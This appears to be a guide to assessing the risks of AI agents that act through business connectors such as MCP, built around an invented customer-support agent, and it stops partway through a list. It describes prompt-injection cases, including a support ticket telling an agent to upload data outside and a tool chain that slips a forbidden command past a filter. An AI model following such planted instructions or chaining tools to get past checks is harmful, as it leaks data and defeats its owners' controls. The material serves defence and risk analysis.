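# Risk assessment methods for AI agents acting through business system connectors

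## How agents act through connectors, and what a risk assessment is

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Organisations have begun to let agents work in business systems such as the company mailbox, the customer database and the billing system. The agent reads or changes data in these systems through connectors, which are software links that each have their own access rights. A risk assessment of such an agent sets out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, so that someone with authority can decide whether to run the agent and within what limits.

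Most of the assessment method predates AI. Agents are the unfamiliar part, and the easiest way to understand them is to follow one through a small task.

### One email, from inbox to reply

An invented company uses a support agent to handle 24,000 customer emails a year. The agent has one connector each to the mailbox, the customer records and billing, which let it send replies, read and edit customer records, and issue refunds of up to $200. The figures and the failures described later are also invented.

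A customer writes that a $40 order appears twice on her card statement. What happens next goes roughly like this:

1. The software around the model puts the text of the email into the model's input, along with the company's standing instructions and a list of available tools: read record, edit record, issue refund, send reply.
2. The model produces a tool call, which is one request to a connector. Here the call asks for the record that matches the sender's address.
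3. The connector checks the credential that comes with the call, a secret or token with which the agent proves that it may act. It also checks the permission scope, the set of actions and data that the connector allows the agent.
4. The customer database looks up the record.
5. The connector passes the result back, the record joins the email in the model's input, and the model chooses the next call.

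The record shows two charges of $40. The model therefore calls for a $40 refund, then an edit noting the refund on the record, then a reply to the customer. That makes four tool calls for one simple email. If every email took four, the agent would make 96,000 calls a year, more than anyone at the company would watch one by one.

The check in step 3 verifies only that this credential may issue refunds of this size. A $40 refund to the wrong customer would pass, because the check does not cover whether the refund is correct or who prompted it.

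Of the agent's four tools, only "read record" makes no changes. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists whether an agent has read or write access among the factors that determine the size of a possible loss, since an agent that can only read a database cannot damage it. But if the agent can also send email, it can leak anything it can read.

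### The Model Context Protocol

A company can build these links its own way, but many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard for describing tools to an agent and passing its calls to them. The project behind it compares MCP to a USB-C port, one plug that fits many devices. When it announced the current version in July, the project reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but the standard is clearly widespread.

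The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides the work between a host, its clients and servers. The host is the application that contains the model. It opens one client for each server, and the server provides access to the business system, so MCP calls the connector a server. Under MCP's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces security policy and consent, while servers should not have access to the whole conversation or to each other. This is good for privacy, but it means that the billing connector receives a refund request without the email that prompted it. Any check that depends on the email has to happen in the host.

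The client asks the server for its tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a definition of the expected inputs. The list can depend on the credential, so that an agent without refund rights never sees a refund tool. The model picks a tool, the client sends the tool's name and inputs, and the server returns the result. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled" and adds that there should always be a human who can deny a call. In a technical standard, "should" marks a recommendation, so a product can conform to MCP without giving a human that ability. The protocol requires input checks and access controls on the server, but it is up to whoever builds the server to add them.

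Two details of the protocol affect risk. In the current version, each request is independent, so a server cannot rely on the connection to identify the customer from the previous call. The model has to carry the customer number between calls. If it puts the wrong number into the refund call, and the credential covers all customers, the call still goes through. Errors also go back to the model so that it can correct its inputs and try again. This helps when a date is in the wrong format, but if the billing system has paid a refund and then failed to confirm it, a second try may pay the customer twice.

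### How this differs from ordinary integration software

Companies linked their systems long before they had agents. An integration between a web shop and a billing system might contain a single rule that refunds the price of an order when the warehouse marks the parcel as returned. A developer wrote the rule, a reviewer can read it, and it works the same way for every parcel.

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) contrasts agents with conventional software. Conventional security review assumes that someone can inspect the code that determines a program's behaviour before release, but nobody can determine an agent's exact sequence of tool calls beforehand. The paper stresses that this is not a defect, since people want an agent to look for another route when the first one fails. MCP also lets ordinary users connect systems that once needed an engineer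 to connect them, which can mean that the engineer's security review no longer happens. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan all work for security and compliance companies and so have some interest in the problem being large, but the point about review holds regardless.

Most agents in companies combine fixed rules with a model that has some freedom, according to IMDA. The invented company could, for instance, hard-code a rule that the agent must look up a record before issuing a refund. Each such rule removes some sequences of actions that an assessor would otherwise have to consider. The assessor cannot check the remaining sequences one at a time and has to ask what the agent's access rights would permit in any of them.

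The other difference is that text the agent reads can change what the agent does. A rule in ordinary software has a fixed place for the customer's message, and nothing in the message can rewrite the rule. An agent's model works out its next step partly from the customer's message.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An attacker can exploit this with prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. Errico and colleagues give a customer-service example. A customer opens a support ticket saying that, to debug the problem, the agent needs to collect the logs from every data warehouse it can reach, compress them and upload them to an outside address. The attacker needs no direct access to the company's systems, only the ability to write to customer support.

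Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a careless program runs them. Developers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the same fix for agents. A language model receives instructions, emails and customer records as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no internal boundary between instructions and information. Training and filtering can make an attack harder, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate the vulnerability, and advises organisations to plan for the remaining risk. The post suggests estimating the potential loss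 by assuming that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and asking what the worst outcome would be.

The underlying problem is older. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates it with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code for the machine, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler had the right to write there, so the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost. A confused deputy is a program that, like this compiler, has high access rights and can be used by someone who lacks them. The compiler, as Hardy put it, "serves two masters", and it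 had no way to keep their authority separate.

The support agent is in the compiler's position. A stranger who emails the company has no right to open other customers' records, but the agent does, and the stranger's words become part of its input. Hardy could repair the compiler by making it present the right authority with each request. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no equivalent repair exists inside the model. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds that when a trusted agent carries out an attacker's request, the company may take longer to notice because the audit log records a legitimate action by a legitimate account.

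### Four ways the example can fail

A failure scenario describes a sequence from a cause, through the agent's actions, to a named loss. The invented company has four of them:

- (A) An attacker plants instructions in an email, and the agent sends other customers' records to the attacker.
- (B) The agent refunds the wrong customer or refunds twice, with no attacker involved.
- (C) Someone steals a connector's access token and uses it from outside.
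- (D) The agent overwrites many customer records in a mistaken clean-up.

Prompt injection causes only one of the four cases. B and D are plain mistakes. In C the thief can bypass the model, so even careful work on the model's behaviour would not prevent the theft. A company is likely to miss C if it thinks of agent risk as an "AI problem", and to miss B and D if it thinks of it as a hacking problem.

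### The vocabulary of risk

The standard American text on the subject is the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It treats risk as typically a function of the harm if an event occurs (impact) and the chance that it occurs (likelihood). Likelihood needs a time frame. Suppose the support agent makes a wrong refund once in every 1,000 emails. Over a year, that comes to 24 wrong refunds, which cost at most $4,800 with the $200 limit. Scenario A, by contrast, may never happen, but a single email could expose a large part of the customer database.

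A control is any measure that makes a scenario less likely or less damaging, such as a tighter permission scope or an approval gate, where an action waits until a person allows it. Inherent risk is the risk of a scenario before the company counts its controls, and residual risk is the risk that remains afterwards. Assessors have to imagine the inherent risk, because no company runs an agent without any controls. Unless they agree which safeguards to leave out of that estimate, two assessors can score the same scenario quite differently. The $200 limit in the example is a control, but it counts here as part of the agent's basic design, so inherent risk means the risk with only that limit in place.

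Risk appetite is the amount of risk an organisation has decided to accept. It can differ by type of loss. For example, the company might accept an occasional mistaken refund but refuse any appreciable chance of leaking customer records. The risk register is the organisation's list of scenarios, with the scores, controls and person responsible for each.

### The steps in order

Most organisations can borrow the overall process from general practice. *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, is the International Organization for Standardization's guideline for risk of any kind, and ISO confirmed it as current in 2023. Its process begins with scope, context and criteria, followed by the identification, analysis and evaluation of risks, and then their treatment. Monitoring and record-keeping are also part of the process. NIST divides an assessment into preparing, conducting, communicating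 and maintaining it, and places the response to risk in a separate stage. Both schemes therefore put the choice of controls after the assessment, although people tend to call the whole process a risk assessment.

Applied to an agent with connectors, the steps are:

1. Decide what the assessment covers and how much risk the organisation will accept.
2. Map what the agent can read, change and send.
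3. Write out the failure scenarios.
4. Score the likelihood and impact of each one to get its inherent risk.
5. Choose controls.
6. Score the scenarios again with the controls in place, and compare the residual risk with the risk appetite.
7. Enter the results in the risk register, watch how the agent behaves, and repeat the work when something changes.

The assessment can end at step 1 with a decision not to use an agent. IMDA notes that a fixed workflow serves some jobs better. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, that rules out the invented support agent, which handles personal data and pays out money. IMDA's more permissive advice is to weigh the risks against the benefits and limit the agent's access. A company that follows it is then responsible for showing that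 those limits work.

Neither ISO 31000 nor SP 800-30 was written for agents, and opinions differ on how much that matters. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks. Errico and colleagues object that established standards contain no specific controls for tool calls that an agent generates as it works. The two positions are compatible, because the existing sequence of assessment steps works well enough for agents even though the scenarios and controls need rethinking.

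The resulting scores are less precise than they look in a table. NIST cautions that risk assessments are often not precise measurements, and that they reflect the quality of the data and the skill of the people involved. Assessments also go out of date. For the support agent, a new model, a fourth connector or a higher refund limit would each be reason enough to return to step 2.

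## Mapping what an agent can read, change and send

After setting the scope of the assessment, a company maps what the agent can read, what it can change, and how information or money can leave the company through the agent. It does this before writing failure scenarios because the agent's access limits which failures are possible. For example, an agent with no access to payroll cannot leak salaries.

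The support agent's four tools are easy to list, but a list of tools can be a poor guide to what an agent can do. Assessors disagree about what to list instead.

### Tools, capabilities and workflows

GovTech Singapore, the Singapore government's technology agency, has an Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework for organisations with too many agents to study each one from scratch. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) builds the framework around capabilities, the kinds of action an agent can carry out on its own, whatever tool it uses.

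The framework treats tools as too fine a unit and assesses capabilities instead. Several competing products let an agent search the web, and a company that wrote separate rules for each would never finish. A single product can also permit many actions. GitHub's MCP server, for example, lets an agent read proposed code changes and commit its own code. Assessing capabilities lets a company match its scrutiny to the agent. In the framework's worked examples, 38 risks from a draft list apply to a research assistant with three capabilities, and 48 to a coding agent with seven. Finally, people without technical training understand "can make payments" better than the name of a tool. This may be the strongest argument in practice, because the person who accepts the risk is often not an engineer.

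The framework has 13 capabilities. The support agent's refunds fall under "business transactions", its replies under "official communication", and its work on customer records under "file and data management". Suppose a developer replaces "read record" and "edit record" with a single tool, "run query", which sends the customer database any command the model writes. The agent now has three tools instead of four, but it can copy or delete the whole database in one call.

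The swap does not change the capability list either. ARC's "file and data management" covers creating, reading, modifying and querying data, so the agent has that label before and after the swap. The list works better for tools that span several categories. A tool that can run any command on a computer, for example, would be listed under code execution, file management and system management. The list is probably good enough for sorting fifty agents into riskier and safer ones. To map one agent, an assessor needs plainer verbs (read, create, change, delete, send, pay) and a note of how many records each one applies to.

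Another difficulty is that some risks arise from two or more capabilities together. Khoo and colleagues place these among the risks likely to remain after controls, which is a late stage to notice them. An assessor who takes the whole workflow as the unit can see combinations earlier, though this takes more work per agent. The assessor can also use both units, listing permissions by verb and then following the workflow through them.

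### Action-space and autonomy

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what it can do, from its autonomy, which is how freely it decides what to do. Action-space depends on the agent's tools and the permissions on them, while autonomy depends on its instructions and how closely people are involved. In IMDA's example of a software engineering agent, one version can search and read any file without asking but can't change anything, so it has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. Another version has a larger action-space but less autonomy, because it can browse the web and modify files only with a person's approval at each step.

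If standing instructions tell the support agent to open only the sender's record, they reduce its autonomy but leave its action-space unchanged, because its credential still opens every record. The two are easy to confuse, and a manager may wrongly report that the agent "only sees the customer's own data". A planted email works by displacing such instructions. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, is to enforce human approval through the system where possible, since the agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt. In scenario C the instructions have no effect, because the thief bypasses the model.

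The assessor should base the map on the permission settings in the business systems. The agent's prompt and the developer's description are useful for judging autonomy, but neither limits what the agent's credentials can access.

An agent that operates a computer through its screen and mouse is hard to map from its tool list, which might have only one entry. IMDA notes that such an agent can do anything a person could do with that computer and browser, so the map has to cover every system the logged-in account can reach.

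### Permissions that are dangerous together

Some permissions that do little harm alone can do great harm when combined. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the best-known combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instructions hidden in the untrusted content, collect private data and send it out.

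Errico and colleagues recast the trifecta as three systems: one that brings in instructions, one that holds the data, and one that sends the data out. They imagine a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, an email account and the customer support system. An instruction planted in any of these can direct the agent to data in the rest.

The support agent does this with only two systems, because the mailbox both receives and sends messages. "Send reply" answers only the person who wrote, but this restriction doesn't protect the company in scenario A, where that person is the attacker.

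Routes for sending data out of the company are also easy to overlook. If the agent can attach a note to a refund and the billing system prints that note on the customer's receipt, the agent can use the refund tool to send the customer data as well as money. For each tool, the assessor should ask whether anyone outside the company ever sees what the agent enters.

Removing any one of the three elements breaks the attack, so Errico and colleagues suggest being selective about which tools to enable. The support agent cannot easily do without any of the three, since its job is to read strangers' emails, look up their records and reply. The company will have to limit each element instead.

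The trifecta tests only for data theft, so an agent that passes may still be dangerous. An agent that cannot send data out can still follow a planted instruction to wipe the records it is allowed to edit, and scenarios B and D can occur without an attacker.

### Taint tracing

The trifecta shows that a leak is possible. An assessor can find the path it would take through taint tracing: marking the data that an outsider could have written and following it through the workflow to see what it reaches. IMDA recommends this for complex agent systems and refers organisations to Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) for guidance.

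CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), an addendum to the agency's guidelines on securing AI systems, explains how system owners can map an agent's workflows and find the points an attacker could exploit. The agency released it in June after a public consultation. Its use cases include coding assistants, automated fraud detection and automated client onboarding. Client onboarding is the most similar to the support agent, since both typically take in material from people the company does not know and then act on internal records.

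Applied to the support agent, a trace goes like this:

1. Draw the workflow. An email arrives, the model reads it, and the agent looks up a record, issues a refund, edits the record and replies.
2. Mark every input that an outsider can write. The text of the email is one. The sender's address is another, because a sender can forge it, and the agent uses it to choose the record.
3. Follow the marked data forward. It enters the model's input, where nothing reliably separates instructions from information. Everything the model produces afterwards therefore counts as tainted, including the inputs to its tool calls.
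4. Follow it into storage. If the agent's note on the customer record repeats words from the email, the record is tainted too. The attacker's text can return weeks later, when the agent opens that record to answer an honest question.
5. List the actions that tainted data reaches. Here these are the refund, the edit and the reply.
6. Beside each action, write down what check, if any, stands in the way.

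In ordinary software, taint spreads along paths that a programmer wrote, and it often stops at a check. With an agent, it spreads to nearly everything after step 3. Tracing it is still worthwhile because it reveals the forged address and the returning note, which the tool list doesn't show and which each need their own control.

Khoo and colleagues object that a taint-tracing approach from Nvidia is highly complex for developers without security training. This objection is stronger for a group of agents that pass work to each other than for one agent with three connectors, whose trace fits on one page.

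### Searching for dangerous combinations at scale

Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, tried to find dangerous combinations automatically. Between April and July 2025 they collected the code of public MCP servers from GitHub and four online marketplaces. Removing dead links and duplicates left 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools.

SCAN-MCP first finds the code behind each tool. A language model then proposes where outside input enters the tool and what sensitive operation that input could reach. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, the model judges whether the first tool's output or side effect could feed or enable the second. Fixed rules keep only chains of up to four tools that start with untrusted input and end in a sensitive operation. Finally, the model drafts an attack with a visible effect, such as a new file, and the program files a report.

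In one example, a server has two tools. "execute_command" runs commands but refuses dangerous ones, such as the command to delete files. "write_file" only saves text. An attacker uses "write_file" to save a script containing the forbidden command, then asks "execute_command" to run the script. "execute_command" allows this because the request doesn't itself contain the forbidden command. A reviewer who checked each tool separately could have approved both.

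SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422, or 31%, involved a chain of tools. To see how many were real, the researchers sampled 100 servers and tried the reported attacks by hand on isolated machines. They reproduced 105 of 130 single-tool reports and 19 of 20 chain reports. They then repeated the 19 successful chain attacks using only the final tool in each chain, and none worked, which is good evidence that the danger in those cases came from combining the tools. Three existing scanners, as the researchers configured them, reported no chains on the same sample.

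The 31% is a share of the program's reports, and Zha and colleagues warn against reading it as the share of servers with a flaw. The 19 confirmed chains came from nine of the 100 sampled servers. The program also misses some chains. Switching off its filters let the researchers confirm eight more, but it also produced far more false alarms. Servers with 50 or more tools supplied about 31% of the chain reports in the full collection but none in the sample, so nobody has checked how accurate the program is on the largest servers. The collection dates from mid-2025, which is old for software that changes this fast.

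Two other limits matter more for a company with an agent like the one in the example. First, the study assumes that an attacker can call the tools, through prompts or directly, so it shows what a chain of calls would do but not how often a planted email would lead a model to make those calls. Second, it covers only chains within a single server. The support agent's worst chain runs across two connectors, from the customer records to the mailbox, so SCAN-MCP would not have checked for it.

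The support agent's four tools form 12 ordered pairs, few enough to check by hand. A set of *n* tools has *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, so a server with 22 tools has 462, which would be hard to check without some automation.

### The map for the support agent

The map below assumes only the basic design, in which each refund has a $200 limit and the credentials cover all customers.

| Connector | Data the agent can read | Changes it can make | Outward routes | Reversibility |
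|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Customer emails, which anyone can write | Sends replies in the company's name | Email to whoever wrote in, including an attacker | None once the email has gone |
| Customer records | Every customer's record, including earlier notes | Edits any record | None directly, but the agent can copy what it reads into a reply | Good if the company keeps earlier versions, otherwise poor |
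| Billing | The result of each refund request | Issues refunds of up to $200 each | Money, and any note that prints on a receipt | Partial, since the company can ask for the money back |

The mailbox and customer records rows together contain all three parts of the trifecta. Billing contributes to a data leak only if refund notes reach customers, but scenario B happens in billing.

The map also shows which limits are missing. Each refund is capped at $200, but the number of refunds is not. If every one of the year's 24,000 emails led to a maximum refund, the company would pay out $4.8 million. Nobody expects this, but the permissions allow it. The edit tool likewise changes one record per call but has no limit on the number of calls, which is enough for scenario D to occur.

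Reversibility should have its own column because it depends on the business as much as on the software. IMDA points out that a change can be hard to undo when it triggers an obligation, such as a sale. It also reports that Dayos, an automation company, sorted the requests its internal IT agent handles into tiers and put password resets and access requests in the lowest, as fully reversible. That seems generous for access requests, since withdrawing someone's access does not undo what they have already read, just as restoring data does not undo a leak.

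The map should also list what each credential permits beyond the agent's tools. If the mailbox token can delete messages, a thief in scenario C could use it to do so even if the agent has no tool for deleting them.

### Agents missing from the map

A company can only map the access of agents it knows it has. IMDA uses the term "agent sprawl" for agents that multiply without central management. MCP makes sprawl easier, and staff who connect systems themselves may find it hard to tell what they are installing. When Errico and colleagues wrote, Slack had no official MCP server, but a public software library offered two unofficial packages with official-sounding names. The MCP registry asked publishers to prove they owned a code repository or web domain, but did not review the code.

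An unknown agent leaves a gap in the map and can also make the maps of known agents wrong. Suppose a salesperson connects a personal assistant to the customer records and lets it browse the web. Customer data can now leave by a route that no map shows. If the assistant also saves text from websites as customer notes, it puts untrusted content into records that the support agent reads. This makes the support agent's map wrong, even though nobody has changed that agent.

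An unofficial connector can make the map wrong in a similar way. Errico and colleagues mention an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that silently copied every outgoing message to attackers. A company using it would have listed the right connector but missed one of the places it sent data.

The remedy is an inventory of agents that lists each one's owner, connectors and permissions. Khoo and colleagues propose that developers declare their systems' capabilities on simple forms, which a central team then checks. This works for people who know they are building an agent, but the salesperson probably thinks of the assistant as an app and will not fill in a form. Errico and colleagues instead suggest a private registry of approved servers, or a gateway that all agent traffic must pass through.

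Mail, customer and billing systems can usually list the applications that have access to them, so a company can also compare those lists with its inventory. This will expose many unknown agents, but not those that work through an employee's ordinary login, because their actions look like the employee's own in the business system.

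## Finding the ways an agent can fail

The map shows that the support agent can read every customer's record, send email and pay out money, but not how any of this would go wrong. The company must next write failure scenarios. With most methods for finding them, the company starts from a list of known threats or failures and checks which ones apply. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) instead starts from the losses the company wants to avoid and works back to the actions that could cause them.

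### What a usable scenario contains

Suppose the company's risk register lists "data leakage". At least three events would fit that entry. A planted email could make the agent send out records, a thief could copy records with a stolen token, or the agent could confuse two customers called J. Smith and send one the other's address. These events differ in likelihood and in how many customers they affect, so nobody can give the entry a sensible score. Better filtering of incoming email might help with the first but would do nothing about the other two.

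A usable scenario includes a cause, the agent's actions, the affected system and the loss. In Scenario A, an attacker sends a support email with planted instructions, and the agent opens other customers' records and copies them into its reply. The affected systems are the customer records and the mailbox. The attacker gets other customers' names, addresses and orders, and the company has to deal with a data breach. In Scenario C the agent does nothing, so the assessor writes down the thief's calls in place of the agent's actions.

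*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, distinguishes a failure mode from a risk. A failure mode is the mechanism by which a system can fail, while a risk also includes the failure's probability and severity. A good scenario describes the mechanism in enough detail to estimate both.

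Scenarios can also be too narrow. A company that wrote one for every possible wording of a malicious email would never finish. It helps to split a scenario only where its variants need different controls. By that rule, B should be two scenarios, since checking the customer's identity would not stop a duplicate refund. The company keeps B as one entry because the loss is similar, but it still has to address both causes.

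### The procurement agent

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an organisation whose procurement agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's access rights, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal.

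The cause here is the takeover of the tool. The agent's actions are the contract changes and payment approvals, and the affected systems are the contract store and the financial systems. The weakest part is the loss, which the agencies do not describe. An assessor would want to know how large a payment the agent can approve and whether the organisation could recover the money.

The story is most useful for showing the conditions around the cause. The organisation granted too much access, never reviewed it again, let other agents rely on this one and had no alert for unusual payments. Correcting any of these could have stopped the attack or limited the damage. A scenario consisting only of "attacker compromises procurement agent" would have left them all out.

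The scenario is unclear about how the attacker uses the agent's privileges, because the attacker both "inherits" them and sends the agent carefully crafted requests. If the tool holds the agent's credential, the attacker can use the credential directly. If the tool only returns text to the agent, the attacker has to get the model to act on that text. A company adapting the scenario should decide which route it means, since protecting credentials helps with the first and limiting what the model can do helps with the second.

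Another scenario in the guidance is closer to the support agent. An organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to an agent that sorts support tickets, without properly reviewing what the component can access. The system checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker who compromises the component can use account functions that should require a new check. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. None of scenarios A to D begins with a compromised component, so the support company would have to add such a scenario if it installed a similar component.

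### The ARC formula

GovTech Singapore's ARC framework, which sorts agents by capability, also has a formula for writing risks. Khoo and colleagues combine an element of the system, a failure mode and a hazard. The elements are four components (the model, tools, instructions and memory), three aspects of design (how agents fit together, their access rights, and monitoring) and the 13 capabilities. There are three failure modes:

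- Agent failure, where the agent performs badly, is unreliable or pursues the wrong aim.
- External manipulation, where an attacker tricks the agent.
- Tool or resource malfunction, where something the agent relies on fails, is inadequate or has been compromised.

The hazards fall into nine categories, including harm to data, loss of control over access, and misrepresentation. For example, combining "file and data management" with agent failure and harm to an application gives the risk that an agent overwhelms a database with repeated queries.

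The formula's 20 elements, three failure modes and nine hazards give 540 combinations. Many make no sense, and Khoo and colleagues give the example of a tool malfunction in the agent's instructions. They suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. Their draft register has 46 entries, but their coding example draws 48 from it, so the two probably come from different drafts. The filter keeps the register manageable but removes any failure that nobody has written about, which could easily include a fault in a connector that the company built for itself.

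The draft register describes scenario D almost exactly, as unintended overwriting or deletion of data. Its entry on leaked transaction credentials covers much of scenario C, and scenario A combines two entries, prompt injection through data and exposure of sensitive data. Scenario B fits less well because the nearest entry concerns transactions outside the agent's approval limits, and a duplicate $40 refund is well within the $200 limit. Losing money is also not one of the nine hazards, so a company whose agent makes payments should probably add it.

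An ARC risk statement is still shorter than a scenario. It gives a type of cause and a type of harm, and the assessor has to fill in what the agent does between them.

### OWASP's threat lists

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, has two lists of security risks for agents. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) describes 17 threats and suggests mitigations for each. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced a shorter list of ten risks, from "agent goal hijack" to "rogue agents", in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. They stress that these risks are not theoretical, although only six of the entries in the announcement name an incident.

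The longer list is better for writing scenarios because it comes with questions that lead to the relevant threats. One question is whether the agent relies on stored memory. The support agent does, because it writes notes on customer records and reads them later, though its developer might answer no because the agent starts afresh with each email. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker puts false refund policies into a memory shared by several customer service agents, and the other agents then follow them. An attacker could do something similar through the support company's customer notes.

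Scenario A matches OWASP's "tool misuse" threat, which includes cases where an agent reads manipulated data and then misuses tools it has permission to use. Scenario C matches OWASP's identity threat, which includes stealing an agent's identity to bypass its conversational interface and safeguards.

B and D are harder to place because most of the threats on OWASP's list involve an attacker. The main exception is "misaligned and deceptive behaviours", where an agent pursues its goal by harmful means. OWASP distinguishes this from random error. D might qualify if the agent deleted records to tidy the database, but B, a duplicate refund after a timeout, does not fit anywhere. This limit is reasonable for a list of threats, but a company that used only this list might conclude that its agent is safe as long as nobody attacks it.

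The OWASP guide also leaves out general threats to web applications, APIs and language models, which other OWASP guides cover. The support company needs those guides too, since an ordinary security hole in a connector would expose the same records.

### MAESTRO's layers

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that older methods do not cover agents well. The best known is STRIDE, Microsoft's set of six threat types: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Huang considers it a good start but says it omits attacks on machine learning and deals poorly with autonomous behaviour.

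Huang's alternative, MAESTRO, divides the technology around an agent into seven layers. These are foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the "agent ecosystem" where agents interact with users and business applications. The assessor reviews the threats listed for each layer and then considers how the layers affect each other.

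For the support agent, this turns up a risk that A to D do not cover. Sensitive data could leak through logs and dashboards, a threat listed in the evaluation and observability layer, because the company's logs would contain customers' emails and records. Other threats hardly apply to a company with one internal agent, such as the manipulation of agent marketplaces and pricing, which is among the 13 threats in the ecosystem layer.

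OWASP suggests that practitioners consider MAESTRO but did not adopt it for its own list, partly because formal methodologies can deter newcomers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has since expanded the framework to ten layers in three domains in *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which it released for open peer review in June. The extra layers may help practitioners catch more threats, but they will also make the exercise longer.

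### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on machines and industrial processes long before AI agents existed. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes it as a forward-chaining technique. The analyst takes one component or function at a time, asks how it could fail, and traces the causes and effects. An extended form of FMEA also ranks the failures, usually by severity and probability. A fault tree works backward from an unwanted event to its causes.

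*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI systems by linking each failure mode to its causes, the signals that would reveal it, and controls. The tool failures it covers include timeouts, inconsistent behaviour and changes to an interface. A timeout in the support agent's billing connector would look like this:

| Part of the analysis | Entry for the billing connector |
|---|---|
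| Failure mode | The connector pays a refund but does not confirm it |
| Cause | The billing system responds too slowly |
| Effect | The model tries again, and the customer gets the money twice |
| Signal | Two equal refunds on one order within minutes |
| Control | The billing system rejects a second request with the same reference number |

This is more precise than anything the threat lists offer for B, and the signal is also useful because the analyst has to ask how anyone would notice the failure. FMEA has more trouble with A, where no component breaks. The mailbox delivers the email, the database returns records the credential is allowed to open, and the connector sends a valid reply. The analyst could count the model's response to planted instructions as a failure mode, but would still have to connect it to the other components to see the loss.

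### Starting from losses

STPA addresses this weakness. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) traces STPA to the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's work on accidents. On this view, most accidents in complex software systems begin with unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. The Tymshare compiler that overwrote the billing file is an example, since no part of it was broken.

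An analyst using STPA first lists the losses, then the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what can direct each part of the system. For every control action in the diagram, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe and turns the answer into a constraint. For the support agent, the most important control action is a tool call.

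The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend STPA for agents because they consider component-level analysis insufficient. They also recommend its security extension, STPA-Sec, and a related method called CAST for investigating incidents. Their guidance contains no worked example, but other researchers have produced some.

### The calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. The agent can list events, update an event and send an email. In the paper's example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when they already have a work meeting with a colleague. The agent offers to move the meeting and the user agrees. The agent then discloses details of the appointment in its email to colleagues, even though nobody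 has attacked it and moving the meeting was sensible.

Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA as follows:

1. Identify the stakeholders. The user is a direct stakeholder, and the other people at the meeting are indirect ones.
2. List what each stakeholder values and turn it into a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The attendees value timely communication, so late news of a change is another.
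3. Work out which behaviour could cause each loss, such as putting private information in an email.
4. Decide which losses are important enough to address, and write requirements. Here, notification emails must contain only essential event details unless the user authorises more, and the agent must promptly tell all other attendees about a change.
5. Turn the requirements into rules that software can check.

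Step 5 matters because a program cannot reliably judge what counts as "essential". The data-flow rule makes every event private to its attendees. Anything derived from private information is at least as private, and an email must leave out anything its recipient is not allowed to see. The ordering rule requires the agent to follow each update with one email to every attendee.

The data-flow rule would have protected the user by keeping the appointment's details from Bob, who was not attending. It would have worked even if no software recognised the appointment as sensitive. A filter based on a language model would have to infer from the title that the appointment was private, and it might miss some private events and block harmless ones.

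Doshi and colleagues sort the rules into four tiers of enforcement:

- A blocklist forbids certain flows, such as private data going into an email.
- A mustlist requires others, such as an email to each attendee after an update.
- An allowlist lets safe flows proceed without asking the user. The first notification to each attendee is one.
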